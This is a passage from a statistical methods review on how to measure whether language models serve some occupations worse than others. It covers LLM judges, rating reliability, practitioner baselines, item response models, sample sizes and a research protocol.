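The last column is the most relevant to occupational skew. GPT-OSS-120B and the more lenient Qwen judge disagreed with workers on 31% of occupations. A rule that accepts every answer does just as well, because workers accepted most answers in most occupations. These judges were therefore almost useless for telling well-served occupations from badly served ones. Lyu and Thompson report how many verdicts differed but not which occupations each judge marked most harshly, so we can't tell whether the strict judges graded answers for welders, for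 example, especially harshly.

A judge can get better at ordering answers while its occupation averages get less accurate. When the fine-tuned Qwen model switched from scoring answers one at a time to scoring five together, with worked examples, it ordered more pairs correctly, but its correlation with the workers' occupation averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Lyu and Thompson set thresholds for this result in advance and confirmed it on separate data. A likely reason is that the judge began to grade on a curve. If it spreads its scores over each set of five answers, a good set and a poor set end up with similar averages. The other models showed no clear decline of this kind, so the problem may be specific to this model.

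Researchers who choose a judge only by its ordering accuracy can end up with a poor one for comparing acceptance rates. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half of the test tasks and tried it on the rest. Choosing by ordering accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 points in the acceptance rate. Choosing by acceptance-rate error reduced this to 5.8 points and lowered ordering accuracy by less than two points.

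### How reliable are the workers' averages?

A judge can't closely match the workers' average ratings for each occupation if those averages are mostly noise. Each answer in the audit has only one worker's rating, so when the judge and the worker disagree, there is no second worker's rating to help tell which was unusual. The typical occupation in the test set also has only two examples of work, each with about five answers.

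To measure the noise, Lyu and Thompson split each occupation's raters into two random halves, averaged the ratings in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across occupations. The median correlation $r$ over 200 such splits was 0.049. Because each half has only half the ratings, they adjusted this figure with the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{2 \times 0.049}{1.049} \approx 0.093$$

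Reliability ranges from 0, when the averages are all noise, to 1, when they contain no noise. With a reliability of 0.093, we would expect even a perfect judge to correlate with the workers' averages at only about $\sqrt{0.093} \approx 0.30$. The fine-tuned Qwen model's correlation of 0.254 looks much better compared with 0.30 than with 1, though the reliability estimate is imprecise.

The occupation verdicts need the same caution, because many of the workers' majorities could change with a different sample. Lyu and Thompson repeated the comparison on the 102 occupations with the most stable majorities, and the judges still disagreed with workers on 14.7% to 84.3% of them. Noise in the ratings also can't explain why Opus scored answers so much lower on average, because random errors would tend to cancel over thousands of answers.

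Reliability is higher for job families (0.731) than for single occupations because each family pools many more ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that researchers would need about 40 times as many ratings per occupation to reach a reliability of 0.8, or about 600 instead of the roughly 15 in the test set.

### Answer keys

An answer key gives the judge less room for opinion. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used this approach on 200 tasks from 83 occupations. For each task, a professional wrote a marking scheme with an average of about 71 criteria, each stating a value or feature the work should contain. The judge only had to decide whether each criterion was met. On a sample of 50 tasks, it agreed with experts on 96.2% of these decisions, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

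This is far better than the agreement on overall quality in GDPval, but the two figures measure different things, and Singh and colleagues checked only the more important criteria. The method is still expensive, because an expert spent three to eight hours preparing each task. It also makes strictness depend on whoever writes the key instead of on the judge. A key therefore works best for questions with a definite answer, such as an exposure limit.

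### Panels of judges

Several judges voting together might seem fairer than one, and ORQA used a panel of three to mark written answers. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two short texts relate, and compared their votes with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth depends on the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors:

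$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. It was 72.0% accurate on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and the best judge was more accurate than the panel on two others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that a panel's size matters less than how much its members' errors depend on each other.

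Panels are even less help with strictness, because the average of several strict judges' scores is still strict. The panels in Lyu and Thompson's audit still scored answers about 1.3 points lower than the workers did. If every model knows little about sheet metal work, adding more models won't supply that knowledge. Disagreement within a panel could still help choose which answers a practitioner should check.

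### Calibration on practitioners' ratings

Calibration uses a sample of human ratings to correct a judge's scores. For example, if workers gave an average of 7 to the answers that a judge scored 4, the correction changes the judge's 4 to a 7. Lyu and Thompson learned these corrections from some tasks and tested them on others. The corrections removed almost all of the difference in average score, leaving at most 0.003 points.

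However, the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Some of the remaining variance is noise in the ratings, but the judges evidently added little information about which answers a worker would accept. When Lyu and Thompson combined the judges' scores with a small sample of workers' ratings, the estimates were about as precise as those from the workers' ratings alone, so the judges also did little to reduce the number of ratings needed.

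The correction must also suit the figure researchers want to report. Judges calibrated to match the average rating still got the acceptance rate wrong by a median of 10.7 points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced this error to at most 0.1 points, but assigning every answer the training data's acceptance rate did just as well. A correct overall rate is therefore not evidence that a judge can compare occupations.

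A single correction for all occupations also doesn't address the main concern about fairness. If a judge is too harsh only on paralegals, a correction learned from all occupations will raise paralegals' scores too little and everyone else's too much. Fiedler found a similar problem when he applied one correction to two models. In biology, the correction made the model that was actually ahead appear to be behind, with a confidence interval that wrongly ruled out a lead. A separate correction for each occupation would avoid this, but it would need so many ratings from each occupation that using the judge would save little work.

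Calibration can also become outdated when the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's audit, switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. If the switch had happened between two rounds of testing, the drop could have been mistaken for a decline in the students' writing. Sunkavalli recommends regrading a fixed set of essays whenever the judge changes.

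### Grading by practitioners

Practitioners are still the best available judges of whether an answer is useful at work, even though those in some occupations may grade more strictly than others. Several practitioners should rate each answer, because a low rating from only one could mean either that the answer is bad or that the grader is strict.

A sensible compromise is to check facts against answer keys and have practitioners grade usefulness. An LLM judge can then grade the usefulness of more answers, but only where a separate sample shows that its grades match the practitioners'. That sample must cover each occupation, or at least each job family, that the study compares.

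Lyu and Thompson propose a reporting standard for studies that use judges. Researchers should state in advance what they want to estimate, then report how well the judge matches people's rankings, including ties, and their score levels. They should also compare the judge with simple baselines such as word frequency, report the reliability of the human ratings, and confirm the final result on data not used to choose the judge. When measuring occupational skew, researchers should also report the judge's bias for each group they compare. Crayton's formula shows that two groups can be compared fairly only if the judge's bias is the same for both or the researchers correct for the difference.

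## Which evaluation design can separate occupational skew from question difficulty and chance?

Even with fair grading, a model can score low on questions for electricians because it knows little about electrical work, because the test builder wrote hard questions, or because the few questions in the test happened to suit it badly. Comparing the model with practitioners on the same questions mostly corrects for difficulty. Only adding more questions reduces the effect of chance, and a reliable comparison of two occupations usually takes hundreds of questions for each.

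### Why scores alone can't separate weakness from difficulty

A simple statistical model shows where the trouble lies. Let $X_{mi}$ be 1 if model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let item $i$ belong to occupation $o$. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(X_{mi}=1)=\theta_m+\beta_o+\gamma_{mo}-b_i$$

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%. The model's general ability is $\theta_m$, and the item's difficulty is $b_i$. The occupation effect $\beta_o$ is how well models in general do in that occupation, apart from item difficulty. The interaction $\gamma_{mo}$ is any extra strength or weakness of one model in one occupation.

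If we add 1 to both $\beta_o$ for electricians and the difficulty of every item for electricians, the two changes cancel and every predicted score stays the same. We can therefore estimate only the difference between $\beta_o$ and the average difficulty of the occupation's items. Testing more models or writing more items of the same kind doesn't help.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, met a similar problem when they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Adding the same amount to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty left their predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. This gives the scale a reference point, but it still measures difficulty for language models. A benchmark on which every model is weak for lack of training data would count as difficult.

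The interaction is easier to estimate, because two models can answer the same items. Let $L_{mo}$ be model $m$'s average log-odds of success on the items for occupation $o$. For two models and two occupations,

$$(L_{mo}-L_{m'o})-(L_{mo'}-L_{m'o'})=\gamma_{mo}-\gamma_{m'o}-\gamma_{mo'}+\gamma_{m'o'}$$

Ability, difficulty and the occupation effects cancel. In an invented example, model A scores 80% on programmers' items and 60% on welders', while model B scores 70% and 30%. If the items within each occupation are about equally hard, A's log-odds fall by 0.98 between the two occupations and B's by 1.69, so B is relatively weaker at welding. It remains unknown whether either model is weak at welding compared with a welder.

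Ho and colleagues found interactions of this kind by comparing models' actual scores with the scores predicted from their general capability. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

An apparent interaction can also come from the items. Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, so if the welding items are sharper, B will fall further behind on them even without any special weakness at welding. Psychometricians add a discrimination parameter to account for this, but it can be hard to estimate reliably. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, estimated item parameters from 102 models' answers to the same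 maths problems in 11 languages. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the difficulty estimates agreed moderately across languages (0.53), but the discrimination estimates hardly agreed at all (0.19). A small team is probably better off with the simpler model that omits discrimination, as long as it is cautious about modest interactions.

### Practitioners as an anchor

To estimate $\beta_o$, researchers need test takers whose ability they can pin down without using the models' scores. Competent practitioners are the natural choice. If practitioners in occupation $o$ have ability $\pi_o$ on their own items, their log-odds of success are $\pi_o-b_i$. Subtracting these from the model's log-odds gives

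$$\theta_m+\beta_o+\gamma_{mo}-\pi_o$$

and the difficulty of the item drops out. The table shows an invented example with one model and two occupations.

| Occupation | Model | Practitioners | Shortfall in points | Shortfall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 50% | 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nurses | 75% | 95% | 20 | 1.85 |

The model scores 25 points lower on the electricians' questions than on the nurses', but the electricians' questions were also hard for electricians. Relative to practitioners in each job, the model does worse on the nurses' questions.

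Points and log-odds agree here, but they can rank shortfalls differently. A model that scores 50% where practitioners score 60% has a shortfall of 10 points, or 0.41 in log-odds. One that scores 90% where practitioners score 97% has a smaller shortfall in points (7) but a larger one in log-odds (1.28), because it makes more than three times as many mistakes as practitioners. Points suit a study of how often workers get a usable answer. The ratio of mistakes matters more where a single mistake can injure someone. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, since the choice can determine which occupation ranks last.

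### What practitioner scores can't fix

The comparison assumes that $\pi_o$ is the same in every occupation, so that a competent electrician is as good at electricians' questions as a competent nurse is at nurses' questions. The test can't check this assumption. If a team recruits senior nurses through a hospital and first-year electricians through a website, the model will look worse at nursing for that reason alone. Giving both groups the same general questions could show whether one group reads more carefully or tries harder, but not whether the two groups are equally good at their own jobs.

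A few unusual recruits can also distort the baseline. If practitioners' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five people has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many questions each answers. With 20 people, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points.

Human baselines also depend on test conditions. An electrician who can't consult the wiring code may do much worse than at work. Comparing that electrician with a model that has web search would make the model look better than it is, and the reverse comparison would make it look worse. Published baselines often leave out these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities,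 asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Occupational studies need the same information for each occupation.

Comparing models with practitioners doesn't correct for some faults in the items. If the answer key repeats a mistake that is common in the trade, practitioners get credit for it and a model that answers correctly doesn't. Removing items that models answer correctly also makes their shortfall look larger, especially in occupations where the filter removed the most items.

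### Screening for items that favour one group

Psychometricians test individual questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. ORQA's question about boarding pay at one airline probably shows DIF, because answering it correctly depends more on where someone works than on how well they know the job.

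One common method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, compares like with like. Researchers sort test takers into bands by overall score and compare the two groups within each band. In band $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers in the first group who pass and fail the item, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the same numbers for the second group, and $N_s$ the total. The common odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

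An odds ratio near 1 means that people of similar ability are about equally likely to pass the item, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of one airline's attendants and 20% of the other attendants passed in every band, the ratio would be 16. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this test to language models, using three ability bands, to find items in a safety benchmark on which models of similar ability score differently depending on their group.

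A test for differential item functioning (DIF) needs the same items in both groups, so it can't compare electricians' questions with nurses' questions, because a question about conduit has no nursing equivalent. Dhar and colleagues could compare a maths problem in English with its translation into Swahili. They took the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, used them to align the two difficulty scales, and then looked for other items that had become easier or harder.

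DIF tests also miss bias that affects every item. The bands come from scores on the test itself, so if every item favours one airline's staff, those staff end up in higher bands. The method is good for removing bad items before researchers compare occupations, but it can't replace the practitioner baseline.

### How much skew does chance produce?

Suppose a model is equally good at every job and answers 60% of all items correctly. With three independent items per job, the chance of getting all three wrong is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. ORQA has 106 occupations with at least three items. Among that many jobs, we would expect about seven to score zero and about 23 to score 100%, and the gap between the best and worst jobs would almost certainly be 100 points. A handful of zeros like ORQA's would therefore be expected even from this model.

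The usual formula for error bars can hide how uncertain a score on a small test is. For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ items, it gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which is zero when the model gets everything wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on this formula are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a score of zero out of three, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 56% and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior from about 1% to 60%, so such a score is compatible with average performance.

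How many items does a team need? For two occupations with true scores $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of items per occupation that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| True scores | Gap in points | Items needed per occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 20 | 90 |
| 65% and 55% | 10 | 370 |
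| 62.5% and 57.5% | 5 | 1,500 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items. These figures are for one comparison that the researchers planned in advance.

Practitioner baselines also need large samples, because practitioners' scores have errors too. In the invented example, the model's shortfall is 15 points larger for nurses than for electricians. With 100 items per occupation and one practitioner answering each item, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 32 points, so even the direction is uncertain. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 256 items per occupation. Fewer are needed if practitioners and the model tend to miss the same items, because subtracting their scores item by item then removes some of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this item-by-item comparison whenever two models answer the same questions,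 and the same reasoning applies to a model and a person.

### When repeated runs help

Running a model again on the same item is much cheaper than writing a new item. But it removes only one source of error, the variation in the model's answers to that item. The other source is which items happened to be in the test. If the test has $n$ items and the model answers each one $K$ times, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

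$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's long-run success rate on an item, which varies from item to item, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its answers to item $i$. More runs shrink only the second term.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. For an occupation with three items, the standard error is then 29 points with one run per item, 22 with three runs and 17 with an unlimited number. Nine items with one run each would also give 17. ORQA's three runs per item therefore reduce the error a little, but adding six items per occupation would reduce it more.

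In matched-pair tests, by contrast, question difficulty cancels, so most of the remaining noise comes from variation between runs. Suppose the true effect of the job title has a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10 across questions. With the same run-to-run variance as before, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a required sample of about 1,080 questions with one run per version, but only 136 with ten runs. A team with few questions and a reasonable computing budget can therefore study the asker effect much more easily than skew between occupations.

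Some teams lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to make its answers repeatable. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items.

### Items that come in groups

All these calculations assume independent items. A test builder may write five questions from one safety manual, and a model that has learned the manual will tend to get all five right. If each document supplies $k$ items and the correlation between their scores is $\rho$, the number of items needed rises by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. With five items per document and a correlation of 0.2, a team needs about 670 items instead of the 370 in the table.

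Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for correlations between related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

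Resampling is a simple way to allow for clusters. The researcher draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many clusters as the original, then recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The choice of cluster depends on the claim. Krishnan and colleagues resampled whole occupations, which suits an overall score meant to apply to occupations in general. A single occupation is only one cluster, so to get an interval for its score the researcher has to resample the documents within it. If the same practitioners answer many items, the analysis must also allow for differences between people. Small datasets need caution here too, because in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations even clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable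 intervals.

### Estimating many occupations at once

A study of 100 occupations can rarely afford hundreds of items for each. Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each occupation's own score and giving every occupation the average. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate the score of subgroup $g$ as

$$\hat\mu_g=\frac{A}{A+\sigma_g^2}\,Z_g+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{A+\sigma_g^2}\,f_g$$

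where $Z_g$ is the subgroup's own score, $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance of that score, and $f_g$ is a prediction from other subgroups. The variance $A$ describes how far true scores typically lie from the predictions.

Suppose the prediction for every occupation is 60% and true scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. If an occupation scores zero out of three, its own score gets 11% of the weight and the prediction gets the rest, so the estimate is 53%. If an occupation scores 40% on 370 items, its own score gets 94% of the weight and the estimate is 41%. In tests on multiple-choice datasets, Fogliato and colleagues found that pooled estimates had about 30% lower mean squared error than raw subgroup averages.

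Pooling pulls the estimates for occupations with few questions towards the average, which can hide the ones that the model serves badly. An estimate of 53% for sheet metal workers, for example, would mostly reflect a shortage of sheet metal questions. A study should therefore publish raw scores and item counts beside the pooled estimates, and add new items where the uncertainty is greatest. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an adaptive version, in which the evaluation stops testing items on which a model behaves consistently and tests the uncertain ones more.

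Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. If researchers compare each of 106 occupations with the average at the 5% level, and no occupation truly differs, about five will still appear significant. There are 5,565 possible pairs, so comparing every pair is worse. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which guards against even one false alarm but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Dhar and colleagues used for their items, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

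$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{M}\,q$$

then flags the first $k$ results. With $q=0.05$, on average no more than about 5% of the flagged occupations should be false alarms. This seems the better choice for a first search, provided that the team tests the flagged occupations again on new items. An occupation that came last among 106 probably had some bad luck as well as a low true score, so its score will tend to rise the second time.

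### Measuring the spread and choosing weights

The simplest measure of skew, the best score minus the worst, exaggerates it when occupations have few items. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same fault in every common summary of differences between groups that they examined. For the variance, they use a correction that subtracts the part due to sampling:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_o(\hat S_o-\bar S)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_o\hat\sigma_o^2$$

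where $K$ is now the number of occupations, $\hat S_o$ is an occupation's observed score and $\bar S$ is the average of these scores. With three items per job and 60% accuracy, sampling alone produces a variance of 0.08, or a standard deviation of 28 points. If the observed standard deviation were 30 points, the correction would leave a true one of about 10.

The usual estimate of the sampling variance $\hat\sigma_o^2$, $\hat S_o(1-\hat S_o)/n_o$, is too small in small samples, by a third on average with three items. Dividing by $n_o-1$ instead of $n_o$ removes this error. Ordinary resampling also fails for the variance between groups, because it adds a second layer of noise to scores that are already noisy. In simulations where all groups had the same true performance, Lum and colleagues' naive 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero. Intervals that subtracted both layers of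 noise contained the true value in 93 to nearly 100% of trials.

An average over occupations needs weights, and the usual choices measure different things. In a hypothetical economy with two occupations, one has a million workers who earn $40,000 each, and a model answers 60% of their questions correctly. The other has 100,000 workers who earn $200,000 each, and the model answers 80% of theirs correctly. The average is 70% with equal weights, 61.8% weighted by employment and 66.7% weighted by the wage bill (total pay). Employment weights describe the typical worker. Wage-bill weights may suit a study of economic output, but they count each better-paid worker five times as much as each of the others, which is hard to defend in a study of who gets worse service.

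Weights can also affect how precisely a test measures each occupation. Krishnan and colleagues initially allocated ORQA's items to job families in proportion to their wage bills. This allocation is efficient for estimating a wage-weighted average, but it gives the fewest items to the families with the smallest wage bills. A study of skew should use about the same number of items for each occupation it compares and apply the weights afterwards.

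Employment and pay don't show how often workers ask a model for help. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights a model's reliability in each field by how much people use it there, and treats those weights as uncertain. But weighting occupations by usage would give little importance to workers who had stopped using chatbots because the answers were bad.

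An average score can't show that one small occupation gets terrible answers. The share of workers whose occupation falls below a minimum score is more informative, but it also needs enough items per occupation. With three items per occupation and a true score of 60% in every occupation, about 35% of occupations would appear to fall below a minimum of 50% by chance.

### What each design can detect

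| Design | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| One model across occupations | Large differences in raw scores | Whether the cause is a weak model or hard items |
| Several models on the same items | A model that is unusually weak in one occupation | A weakness that all the models share |
| Practitioner baseline | Differences in shortfall, including shared weaknesses | Whether the practitioners are equally competent, or whether the answers are useful |
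| Matched pairs | The asker effect | Skew between occupations |
| Preference rankings within an occupation | Which model's answers people prefer | Whether any of the answers are good |
| Worker acceptance | How often experienced people find answers usable | Errors that workers miss, or whether a low rate comes from bad answers, hard tasks or strict raters |

Preference rankings, such as Arena's, are the easiest to misread. The usual statistical model for them assumes that model $m$ beats model $m'$ in occupation $o$ with probability

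$$\Pr(m\text{ beats }m')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{mo}-u_{m'o})}}$$

where $u_{mo}$ is the quality of the model's answers. If every model's answers to welders became worse by the same amount, all the differences would stay the same, and so would the ranking. As Lyu and Thompson note, comparisons of this kind don't provide an absolute level. Adding a welder's own answer to the contest would supply the missing anchor, as the professional's work does in GDPval.

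Worker acceptance is an absolute measure, but it depends on the raters, and the averages for single occupations in the MIT survey were mostly noise. Mixing practitioners' answers with the model answers that workers rate, without labeling either, would show how strict the raters are.

### A protocol for a small research team

A small team can't rank the whole economy, but it can compare three or four occupations properly. This plan assumes three.

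1. **Write down the claim.** An example is "the model's shortfall is larger for electricians than for nurses". State the smallest difference that would matter, the scale (points or log-odds) and the planned comparisons. If the team also wants to claim that two occupations get equally good service, it must set in advance how small a difference counts as equal, because failing to find a gap in a small sample is not evidence that there is none.

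2. **Collect items in the same way for each occupation.** Draw them from the same kinds of source in the same proportions, such as half from forums and half from official guidance. Record the document or thread behind each item. Don't remove items because models get them right.

3. **Have practitioners check the items.** People who didn't write the items should confirm that the questions arise in the job and that the key is correct. Remove questions that depend on one employer or one region, unless the study is about that employer or region. Give a sample to educated outsiders, who may look things up, to check that the questions are specific to the job.

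4. **Run a pilot.** About 50 items per occupation should give rough estimates of the variances and of how strongly items from the same source go together. Use these to set the final number. With 400 independent items per occupation, model scores near 60% and practitioner scores near 80%, the team could detect a difference in shortfall of about 14 points after correcting for three comparisons. Pairing the scores item by item may improve on this, while clustering will make it worse.

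5. **Recruit practitioners under one rule.** For example, require a full qualification and three to ten years' experience in every occupation. Use at least 20 people per occupation and spread the items among them. If an item takes five minutes, one set of answers to 1,200 items takes 100 hours of paid work.

6. **Give people and models the same conditions.** Run one comparison from memory and, if money allows, another in which both can search. Test several models, with no job stated in the prompt. Two or three runs per item are enough.

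7. **Grade the answers without showing who wrote them.** Use keys for facts and practitioners for usefulness. Mix human and model answers, and convert them to a similar length and format where this doesn't change the content. Have two people grade a sample of answers in each occupation.

8. **Analyse the items, not just the averages.** Average the runs for each item, subtract the practitioners' score, and resample by source and by person. Correct for the number of comparisons. Report raw scores, shortfalls, intervals and item counts for each occupation. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that works from a table of items and includes standard tools for clustered errors and power calculations.

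9. **Test the analysis where there is no effect.** Split one occupation's items at random into two invented occupations and run the whole analysis on them, many times over. If it finds a significant gap much more than 5% of the time, the error bars are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model.

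10. **Test the asker effect separately.** Take about 150 of the items and send each one with no job, the relevant job and two unrelated jobs, with ten runs of each version. Keep these results out of the comparison between occupations.

11. **Repeat the main result on new items.** Write a fresh set for the occupation that did worst and for one that did well, and have different practitioners answer them. Publish the items, keys and individual scores, but hold back part of the new set so that later models can't train on it.
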